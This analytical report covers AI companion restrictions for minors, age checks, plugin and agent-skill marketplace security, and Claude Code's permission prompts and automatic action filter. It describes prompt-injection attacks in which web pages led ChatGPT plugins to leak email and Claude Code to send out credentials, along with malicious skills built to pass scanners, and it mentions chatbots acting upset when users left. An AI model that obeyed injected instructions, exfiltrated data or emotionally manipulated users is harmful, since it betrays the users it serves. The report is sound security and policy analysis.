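Character.AI lets people chat with millions of user-created characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide because of his long and intimate conversations with its chatbots. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the wave of lawsuits that followed. Character.AI first tried narrower safeguards, including a tool for parents, a filtered set of characters, limits on romantic dialogue and reminders of time spent on the site (Dataconomy, 2025).

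On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then, according to the company, it limited their chats to two hours a day at first and then lowered the limit. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) and *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) both link the decision to lawsuits and political pressure. By March 2025, Americans who gave their age as under 18 had opened more than 2.1 million accounts, although many may have been idle, according to *Csődbe ment a Character.AI* (Képernyőidő, 2026).

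Meta followed in January 2026. It said that within weeks teenagers would lose access to the AI characters in its apps until it had built a new version with parental controls. The pause covered people who had given a teenager's date of birth and people whom Meta's software flagged as likely teenagers. They could still use Meta's general assistant.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about chatbot companions, probably written by people aged 13 to 17. Some of the writers accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing everything else. One had used an app to cope with mental health problems and could no longer access it. Another described a chatbot that kept making sexual advances after learning that the user was underage. Both accounts are believable, but they support different remedies, because the first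 user needed a service that still offered comfort and the second needed one that stopped when refused.

### Who gets past an age check, and who gets caught by it

A company can enforce a ban on minors only as well as it can identify them. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) distinguishes age verification, age estimation, age inference and parental consent. Verification usually relies on an identity document, estimation often on a picture of a face, and inference on how someone behaves online. By January 2026, OpenAI had begun using age inference in most countries, and adults mistaken for minors can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI began automatically putting young users into a stricter mode in August.

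Nobody appears to have published a sound measurement of how many adults these systems wrongly restrict, or how many minors they miss, on any large chatbot. The nearest figures come from a research tool, a language model that Namvarpour and colleagues used to find posts by teenagers. In a test on 1,000 posts, it identified 74% of those by apparent teenagers. Its other published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the rest.

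If a chatbot's age check had the same error rates, the results for a million users would depend heavily on how many were minors.

| Share of users who are minors | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74,000 | 26,000 | 14,400 |
| 2% | 14,800 | 5,200 | 15,700 |

A service with few minors would restrict more adults than children. A company's check might be more accurate than the research tool, because it can examine months of activity instead of one post. It might also be less accurate, because the posts in the test often mentioned school or parents, and a teenager who wants to keep access has a reason to avoid mentioning them. The researchers also didn't know the writers' real ages.

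An adult wrongly flagged as a minor has to hand over a document or a picture of their face, or accept the restrictions. Some leave instead. One Reddit user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues quit a platform after it restricted their account and asked for a face check, because they feared hackers or being identified.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, says that the company enforced its age rules weakly and that signing up with a false age was easy. Its evidence that young people got in despite the rules is anecdotal, such as the many TikTok posts in which they share their characters and chats. Those posts show that some minors had access at some point, but not how many kept it after November 2025.

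### Whether attached users move to other apps

Some users of AI companions switch to a competitor after a product adds restrictions. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, found people recommending other platforms after Character.AI or Replika tightened its limits. Users have also set up forums with names such as "CharacterAIrunaways" and "replikarefuge".

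Attachment can also keep people from switching to another service. Lai found that relatively few #Keep4o posts described doing so, and suggests that users saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. They protested because no other company could give them the same character. But Lai also cites earlier research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate, in which some users tried to recreate their companion on another service. Whether people switch may therefore depend as much on how they think of the companion as on how easy it is to open another account.

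None of this measures how many users moved elsewhere. Companion chats are private, so researchers can't count them the way they counted posts from Reddit's banned communities. Teenagers whom Character.AI shut out may have stopped using companions, lied about their age, or moved to an app with weaker safeguards. These outcomes have very different consequences for their safety, and nobody outside the companies can say how common each one is.

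Character.AI's finances don't settle the question either. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, but it was losing money heavily before it banned minors, so the filing doesn't show that the ban ruined the business. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal costs. According to the chief executive's court declaration, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

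### Grief as a cost and as a warning

The distress was a real harm, though its extent is uncertain. People lost something that comforted them, and some had paid for it. De Freitas and colleagues cite experimental evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, so a company that removes one may take away a benefit as well as a risk.

Yet users' dependence was also one of the reasons to remove the behaviour. Namvarpour and colleagues collected posts from users, including one who had given up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another who had a panic attack when the site went down. Some chatbots acted upset when users said they were leaving. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who sees attachment itself as a safety problem, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its replacement.

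That argument is dangerous if a company can use it to dismiss any complaint. Users who objected to the routing sometimes had a good point about paying for one model and getting another, however attached they were. But grief doesn't prove that a relationship was good for someone, because people also grieve when they leave a partner who harmed them. To tell a useful companion from a harmful one, researchers need evidence other than how much users miss it, such as whether users slept better or saw more of their friends several months later. The Replika data cover only 26 days after the change, and Lai's cover about a week.

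Teenagers are the hardest case, and people who study it disagree about what to do. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose, of the think tank ITIF, argues for parental controls and targeted safeguards over age verification and blanket bans, which she says are ineffective and would cut children off from helpful tools. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for a legal duty of care for chatbot companies, citing claims that Character.AI contributed to several teenagers' suicides. Such a duty could stop short of a ban, requiring a company to stop sexual advances and get help for a suicidal user while leaving other conversations alone. That is close to what some of the teenagers on Reddit asked for. But Character.AI had tried similar limits before it removed open-ended chat, and the lawsuits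 had continued.

### Notice, phasing and exemptions

The companies differed most in how they treated people who already used the feature.

| Change | Notice | Phasing | Exemption for existing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic roleplay, February 2023 | None | None | Seven weeks later, for accounts opened before 1 February |
| GPT-4o's first withdrawal, August 2025 | None for most users | None | Within days, for paying subscribers |
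| ChatGPT's routing, September 2025 | General plan about four weeks ahead | Only flagged messages | None |
| Character.AI's limits on minors, November 2025 | 27 days | Shrinking daily time limit | None |
| Meta's pause for teenagers, early 2026 | A few weeks | None | None |
| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | 15 days | None | None in ChatGPT |

Only Replika's change and the first withdrawal of GPT-4o came without warning, and they are the only two of the six that the companies reversed. This is consistent with the idea that surprise makes a backlash worse, but six cases can't establish it. Both reversals also served paying adults, who could cancel. Character.AI's teenagers had less influence, and the company could hardly let them back in while it faced lawsuits over harm to minors. Giving notice also prolongs exposure to whatever made the company act, which is a strong reason not to wait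 if the harm is severe.

Luka's exemption best fit the problem the company had created. People who had never used erotic roleplay had no relationship to lose, so withholding it from new accounts caused no grief and stopped new attachments of that kind from forming. The experiment that offered an option to revert also suggests that giving people their companion back eases the loss, though not completely. If Luka had exempted existing adult users in February, it might have avoided most of the distress, provided its age checks worked.

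Exempting existing users makes much less sense when they are the people the company wants to protect. A sudden ban hurts teenagers who depend on a chatbot the most, but they also have the most reason to be covered by it. Phasing in the ban works better for them, because a shrinking daily limit reduces their exposure immediately and gives them time to find other support. Character.AI allowed just under four weeks, which is short for someone who has been using a chatbot in place of friends or a therapist.

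## Security checks added to plugin and skill marketplaces

A company has less control over plugins and skills than over the model that writes its chatbot's replies. Plugins and skills can connect an AI system to email, shops, code or a home computer. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to plugins in March 2023, and users of the agent OpenClaw published tens of thousands of skills in the first half of 2026. The owners of both marketplaces tightened their security checks after outsiders found serious problems.

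### Why add-ons are hard to secure late

An add-on works with whatever access its user has. An email plugin can read the user's mail, and a skill that runs commands can often reach every file the user can. If the marketplace owner cuts off that access, the add-on can't do what people installed it for.

The text an add-on returns is also a risk, because language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message, and an AI system reads and follows them. If a browsing add-on fetches such a page, the model may use a different add-on, such as one for email, to carry out the instructions. Neither add-on has to be malicious, so a reviewer who examines each one separately could reasonably approve both.

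The owner could isolate add-ons from one another and make each declare the access it needs. Doing this is much easier before thousands of people have written add-ons that assume no such limits. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2024) advises designers to consider such protections early, because adding them later can mean rebuilding the platform's basic structure.

### ChatGPT plugins and who fixed them

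A ChatGPT plugin consisted of a service on its author's server and a plain-language description of that service. ChatGPT read the descriptions of all the plugins a user had enabled, chose one that seemed to fit the request, sent it the details and read the reply. The plugins shared one conversation, so text from one could influence how ChatGPT used the others.

A security researcher noticed that text on a web page had made ChatGPT search for flights with the Expedia plugin, although the user hadn't asked for a flight. The researcher next tried a plugin that could read a user's email, offered by Zapier, a service that links other online services. In the demonstration described in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a web page got ChatGPT to fetch the latest email through Zapier and send a summary of it to an outside server. Anyone who could put text on a page, not only its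 owner, could attempt this.

Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. A confirmation link inside the chat would not have been enough, because a malicious page could also have included instructions for ChatGPT to click it. Zapier could protect only its own plugin, so every other developer had to learn about the problem and fix it separately. The researcher contacted many of them, but some never answered.

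OpenAI then published guidance saying it would reject plugins that acted without asking the user first. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* suggests that OpenAI wasn't enforcing this rule. Of 445 approved plugins, 51 used OAuth, a common standard for letting one service act on a user's account with another. The researcher sampled a few of those 51 and found more plugins that a web page could take over. A web page could use one of them, Chat with Code, to make a programmer's private code public.

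The researcher had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times, with little response. Then a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted something to GitHub without being asked. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, OpenAI removed the plugin a few hours after the topic reached the front page of a popular technology forum. OpenAI already had the rule it needed, so it seems to have acted when it did because of the publicity.

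Asking the user before an action also doesn't stop a plugin from leaking what it reads. ChatGPT could display images from any web address, and a prompt injection could make it put private data into the address. Loading the image then sent the data to the site's owner. In December 2023, OpenAI began checking whether an image address was safe before displaying the image. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called this a half-baked solution because OpenAI hadn't blocked outside images altogether and the check didn't yet cover the iPhone app.

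| Fix | Made by | What it left exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that requires a login | Zapier | Every other plugin |
| Rule that plugins must ask before acting | OpenAI, but each developer had to comply | Plugins that ignored the rule, and data that plugins could read |
| Removal of Chat with Code | OpenAI | Other vulnerable plugins |
| Check on image addresses | OpenAI | The iPhone app, and any address the check misjudged |

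Of these fixes, only the check on image URLs changed ChatGPT itself, so only that check protected people regardless of which plugins they used.

### What a systematic review of plugins found

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner examined the 268 plugins that OpenAI's store listed on 6 June 2023. They read each plugin's description and technical specification, then installed and tested the ones that looked risky. They counted plugins that could do harm, but didn't claim that the developers intended any.

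By one count, 37 ChatGPT plugins could manipulate users, 35 could collect more personal data than they needed, and 27 could help someone take over a user's account on another service. Twelve could capture requests meant for a different plugin, and six could take control of the ChatGPT session.

Some examples look like careless design rather than attacks. A plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions instructed ChatGPT to always reply in English. Once a user enabled it, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even if the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. A malicious developer could have used the same method to give ChatGPT more harmful instructions. Another plugin, which managed remote computers, asked people to type their passwords or private keys into the chat.

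OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them, but Iqbal and colleagues describe the process as frail and cite a report that one person was responsible for reviewing all published plugins. OpenAI also said it would remove plugins that changed after approval, but developers ran the plugins on their own servers, so OpenAI couldn't see changes to the code. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the platform host the code, as phone app stores do, and review each update.

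When the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. That may have been true of OpenAI's own systems, but the researchers were also worried about users. At least one plugin developer told the researchers that it had also reported its plugin's problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

### How plugins ended

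OpenAI took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen in November 2023. *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its developer forum, says that users could not start new plugin conversations after 19 March 2024 and could continue existing ones only until 9 April. The reasons appear to have been commercial. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins* reports that chief executive Sam Altman had said plugins lacked "product market fit", meaning too few people wanted them.

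Closing the store didn't remove the risk, because OpenAI moved developers to custom versions of ChatGPT, which connected to outside services in a similar way. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider plugins safer in design than what came later, because plugins ran on their developers' servers instead of the user's computer and could perform only the operations they had declared. They also count OpenAI's mandatory review as a strength, which is generous given how few people seem to have done the reviewing.

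### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Before that, developers had to build a separate connection between each application and each tool. Now a developer can write one "server" for a tool, and any application that follows the standard can use it.

The first version of the specification left out authorization, the rules for deciding which application may use which account. A revision in March 2025 added rules based on OAuth for servers that applications reach over the internet. In June 2025, another revision required applications to state which server each access token, a temporary digital key, was for. This makes it harder for a malicious server to obtain a token meant for another server. Authorization remained optional, and servers running on the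 user's computer could still get credentials from that computer's settings.

These rules control who can open an account, but not what an agent does once it has access. An agent with permission to read someone's email can still obey instructions hidden in one of the messages. The servers also describe their tools in plain language. An agent may treat these descriptions as instructions, and a server's owner can change them after the user has approved them.

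A new version of the protocol also doesn't update the servers already in use. Thousands of independent developers run them, much as independent operators run the networks behind internet routing, and users often install servers directly from their developers. Li and colleagues note that the protocol, unlike the plugin store, came with no mandatory review.

### OpenClaw's open registry

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026. It runs on users' own computers, where it can execute commands, change files and use the internet. Users share skills for it through a public registry called ClawHub.

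A skill is a folder containing a page of written instructions and sometimes a few small programs. The agent reads the instructions when a task seems to call for them. Skills are therefore easy to write, but they can also be harmful without containing any harmful code. For example, a skill for summarising spreadsheets could end with an instruction to "validate" the result by sending the user's spreadsheet to a stranger.

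*ASTELD* (2026), a study of the risks of autonomous agents, reports that ClawHub at first let anyone publish if their GitHub account was at least a week old. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, quoted in The Hacker News, found that OpenClaw had full access to the computer unless the user turned on its sandbox. Someone with a week-old account could therefore publish instructions that an agent might follow with full access to its owner's computer.

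### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reported in early February that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub were malicious. SC Media reports that 335 of them seemed to belong to a single campaign. Many included instructions to install a supposedly necessary program, which then stole passwords and cryptocurrency. On 16 February, Koi raised its count to 824, when the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. *ASTELD* credits the higher figure to Bitdefender, but Koi published it as its own.

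Koc, Rivera and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, report a much lower figure in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). They collected the latest version of nearly every public skill on 31 May, along with the registry's own automated verdicts.

| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
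| 16 February | Koi Security | more than 10,700 | 824 | just under 8% |
| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell because the registry grew even faster. Later reports put the total at 1,184, according to *ASTELD*. The 1,184 is probably a running total that includes skills ClawHub had already removed, whereas the 206 were still public on a particular day, so the figures don't show a simple decline.

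Duplicates also inflate counts of malicious skills. In *From Automation to Infection*, published on 2 February 2026, the Google-owned malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported finding 314 malicious skills from one account. Closing that account would probably have removed most of the malicious skills known at the time. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) started with 703 malicious skills found in public registries, and only 193 remained after they removed duplicates.

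People also disagree about what counts as malicious. VirusTotal separates skills designed to steal data from those written carelessly, for example with a password left in the code. In an analysis cited by The Hacker News, 283 of 3,984 skills exposed passwords or other credentials, which is a serious flaw but not evidence of an attack. Bitdefender estimates that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Even careful labels can be wrong. When Yang and colleagues rechecked 157 skills that an earlier study had confirmed as malicious, they agreed on only 95.

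### The scan that ClawHub added

In February 2026, ClawHub's owners added a button for reporting suspicious skills. Later that month, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on the registry.

ClawHub packs each skill into a single file and computes a hash, a short string that identifies that file. If VirusTotal has already analysed a file with the same hash, it returns the earlier result. Otherwise ClawHub uploads the whole skill, and a language model examines both the instructions and any code. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model rates benign, puts a warning on those it rates suspicious, and blocks downloads of those it rates malicious. It repeats the scan every day in case a previously clean skill has become dangerous.

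The language model was important to these checks because a conventional antivirus scan compares files with known malware, and a skill can be harmful without containing any. VirusTotal describes a supposed Yahoo Finance skill that no antivirus program flagged. The file contained almost no code, but its written instructions were for the user to download and run a program from elsewhere, and that program was the malware.

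When OpenClaw announced the scan, it warned that the scan was "not a silver bullet" and that a carefully worded prompt injection could get through. OpenClaw also expected some false positives and told users that a clean scan didn't mean a skill was safe. In June 2026, researchers reported malicious skills built to pass the scan.

### How well the scanners work

By then ClawHub was using several scanners, and they rarely agreed. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the registry grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days that spring. Users had done little to review the new skills, and 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

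Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners on the 61,990 skills that all three had scanned. One used a language model, another looked for suspicious patterns in the text and code, and the third was VirusTotal. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 skills, or 38%. At least one flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446.

To find out which scanner was right, two people with software security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They drew these from a pool of 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archive from March, then weighted the results so that the percentages below describe the whole pool, though not the whole registry. The reviewers flagged skills that they thought needed human review, which did not mean the skills were malicious.

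| Scanner | Share of skills needing review that it flagged (sensitivity) | False positive rate | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 19% | 67% |
| Pattern matching | 21.67% | 5% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15% | 51% |

Even the best scanner missed nearly four in ten of the skills that needed review. Combining the scanners wouldn't have solved the problem, because about a quarter of the skills that none of them flagged needed review too. The scanners might do better at catching outright malware, which this test didn't measure separately.

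Koc and colleagues think the scanners naturally disagree because they check for different things. In their data, 82% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub classified as malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged only 14. But SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that ClawHub classified as merely suspicious. SkillSpector is designed to detect excessive access and undisclosed behaviour, while VirusTotal mainly detects known malware.

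This explanation is plausible, but NVIDIA makes one of the scanners, so it has an interest in the explanation. The comparison is also partly circular. ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model that had already seen the scanners' results, so the comparison doesn't independently test any of the scanners.

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, most of them written for research. ClawHub's own pattern-matching engine never flagged a harmless skill, but it caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones, which reflects a weakness in the engine and not just a difference in what it looks for. SkillSpector, using the language model GPT-5.4, caught 94% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless ones. The most accurate scanner overall, which no registry had adopted, caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless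 ones.

Those rates would still produce mostly false alarms on a real registry. If 206 of 67,453 skills were malicious, as ClawHub judged in May, the most accurate scanner would catch about 192 of them and wrongly flag about 4,200 others, so around 4% of its flags would be right. The figure could be even lower, because Yang and colleagues left out skills that were risky or suspicious but not clearly malicious, which are the hardest to classify.

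Many false positives come from scanners treating ordinary access as a threat. Yang and colleagues found that 36% of the findings behind false positives involved passwords, settings or other local data. One scanner flagged a phone-call skill for sending an access key to the service that had issued it, which is how the skill logs in. When scanners missed malicious skills, they had often detected the harmful behaviour but rated it as minor or dismissed it.

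Better declarations of access would help, but skill authors rarely supply them. Xiong and Zhang looked for signs that a skill used sensitive abilities, such as running commands or reaching the internet. Of the nearly 154,000 they found, only 450 came from a field in which the author had declared the ability, and the rest came from searching the text. Li and colleagues argue that without binding declarations nobody can tell whether a sandbox is strict enough for a given skill.

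### Warnings on ordinary skills

A scanner that flags too much can be nearly as unhelpful as one that misses things. When Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's public audit reports, SkillSpector was recommending against installing 45.8% of the skills it had examined. Users who see warnings on nearly half of all skills have good reason to stop reading them. But a warning can point to a real weakness even when the author meant no harm. Koc and colleagues mention a television remote control, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that ClawHub marked as suspicious because it didn't properly disclose some of the ways it could receive commands.

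ClawHub has since changed how it presents the results. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes separate ratings for how much power a skill has and how cautious a user should be. A skill that publishes posts on someone's behalf might get a medium risk rating and a suggestion to read the findings, without implying that the skill does anything wrong. The main test is whether a skill's access fits its stated purpose, and "Malicious" is reserved for skills that nobody should install.

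By November 2026 an audit combined SkillSpector, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, and ClawHub's own analysis. VirusTotal, the focus of the February announcement, was no longer listed among these components. ClawHub's *Safety and Operations* includes it only as supporting data that doesn't replace the registry's own analysis. So ClawHub kept the requirement to scan skills but reduced the role of VirusTotal, its first scanner.

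Under a stricter recent rule, OpenClaw rejects any skill that contains a compiled Python program until Tencent fixes its scanner, which can't inspect such programs. The rule follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing anything that hasn't been expressly permitted. It blocks some harmless skills, but their authors can usually supply the source code instead.

ClawHub can make its own registry safer, but attackers can still publish elsewhere, and OpenClaw's users can install skills that never went through ClawHub. Yang and colleagues found no scanner on SkillsMP, a site that indexes more than four million skill files. According to Li and colleagues, a campaign of malicious skills in July 2026 stole login keys from programmers' computers and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

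## Approval prompts and automatic checks for coding agents

If a malicious skill passes a marketplace's scan, the last chance to stop it comes when an agent tries to act on it. Coding agents write and run programs, often on the user's own computer, and their makers have mostly let the user decide whether to allow an action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had permission prompts from the start. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. In March 2026, Anthropic later added an automatic check that approves or blocks actions in the user's place, and it has since made the check the default.

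Most of the companies described so far launched a product with few limits and tightened them later. Claude Code instead began with strict approval prompts, which users gradually stopped reading carefully. Whether the automatic check made it safer therefore depends on how carefully people were still reading the prompts.

### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them, within weeks of launch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users were approving 93% of prompts in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August.

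Most commands are routine, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a plan gives the reader more to disagree with, but they show that users will object to something they have read.

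Many users also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Some allowed every command. Many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can also delete files or send data to a stranger. The share of users with a standing permission was growing by about one percentage point a week, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts people still saw, so it understates how much Claude Code did without anyone's judgement.

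Outside researchers have found similar habits among users of coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This is risky because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code, whereas a faulty line stays in the project, where a colleague or a test may find it later. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without a close look, perhaps because the heaviest users hear of more incidents and see more prompts. Participants were recruited through social media and a paid survey site, so the 61% is not an estimate for all developers.

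People may also become less careful with the code itself. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But some may have learned, correctly, that a particular agent's work was usually sound.

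Even a user who reads every prompt may not learn what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. More attentive users would help with the problem of agents acting without asking, but not much with prompts that lack the necessary information.

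### The sandbox that came first

Anthropic first responded to approval fatigue with a sandbox, which it announced in *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025). Inside it, the agent can change files in the project folder without asking, but it can't change files elsewhere or connect to servers that the user hasn't approved. Anthropic later reported that the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

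A sandbox limits which files and networks an agent can reach, regardless of why the agent is acting. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an Anthropic employee a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions but included a step telling Claude Code to send the employee's login details for a cloud service to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had entered the instructions, a check that compared the agent's actions with the user's wishes would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's file and network access would have stopped this.

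Hard limits also stop useful work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without strict limits like those many companies impose on their computers. The limits lowered the agents' success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised the average cost per task by 16% to 167%. Only seven tasks became impossible under the limits, so much of the loss came from agents failing to find solutions that still existed. The researchers hadn't told the agents about the limits, and a warning might have reduced the loss.

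Users have to configure a sandbox for each new ability they give the agent. Anthropic considered sandboxing safe but too much work to maintain, and many users were turning off the approval prompts instead.

### How the automatic check works

Anthropic released a trial version of the automatic check, which it calls auto mode, in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a safer option for people who would otherwise let the agent do anything. Claude Code handles each action in the following order.

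1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that a narrow standing permission covers. Claude Code ignores very broad permissions, such as one for any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder also go ahead, since the user can normally review and undo them with version control, software that records each change to a project.
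3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the fast filter flags an action, the model considers it again more slowly, reasoning through the case before it decides.
5. If the slower filter also objects, Claude Code blocks the action and tells the agent why, so that the agent can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

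Both filters read only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the filters toward approving an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which a separate program scans for prompt injections. This removes some useful information too. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the filters can't determine whether the agent looked up the job or guessed.

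Anthropic tested the check on three sets of actions before release.

| What Anthropic measured | Fast filter alone | Both filters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unwanted actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, from 1,000 invented attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower filter removes about 95% of the false positives but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test didn't include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

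In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For instance, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, which is related to the request but far more drastic than anything the user authorised.

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, these error rates would mean that only about 17% of blocks were right. That is easier to tolerate than it would be in a chatbot's misuse filter, because the agent, rather than the user, usually has to find another way to do the job. But if most blocks are wrong, the number of blocks is a poor measure of success. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a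 block, and treats this as evidence that the check is working. Yet with a 0.4% false positive rate, a session of 25 harmless actions would have a nearly 10% chance of including a block.

### How people compared with the check

To compare the automatic check with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%.

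Anthropic also reported that the check stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people stopped six that the check had allowed. The rest of the table was calculated by subtraction.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the check and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the 89.0% stopped by the check alone. People caught 13.6% of commands overall, but only six (about 5%) of the 116 that the check missed. If people's catches had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands the check missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, which makes a person a weak backup.

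The study also measured approval fatigue. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate didn't change. Fatigue explains only part of the poor result, because testers who stayed as alert as they were at the beginning would still have stopped only about 180 of the 1,053 commands. Most testers either weren't reading the prompts closely from the start or didn't recognise the danger when they did.

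These testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users because the code they could lose wasn't their own, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, commissioned the study. The published results don't include how often the testers or the check rejected harmless commands, so even a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

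The design also removed the main advantage a real user has over a filter, which is knowing what they wanted the agent to do. A knowledgeable person can recognise a clearly dangerous command from its text, but the user may be the only one who knows whether the agent should delete a particular set of files. Every tester also faced a stream of prompts. Someone who saw one or two a day might read them properly, so the study doesn't rule out keeping a person involved for a few important decisions.

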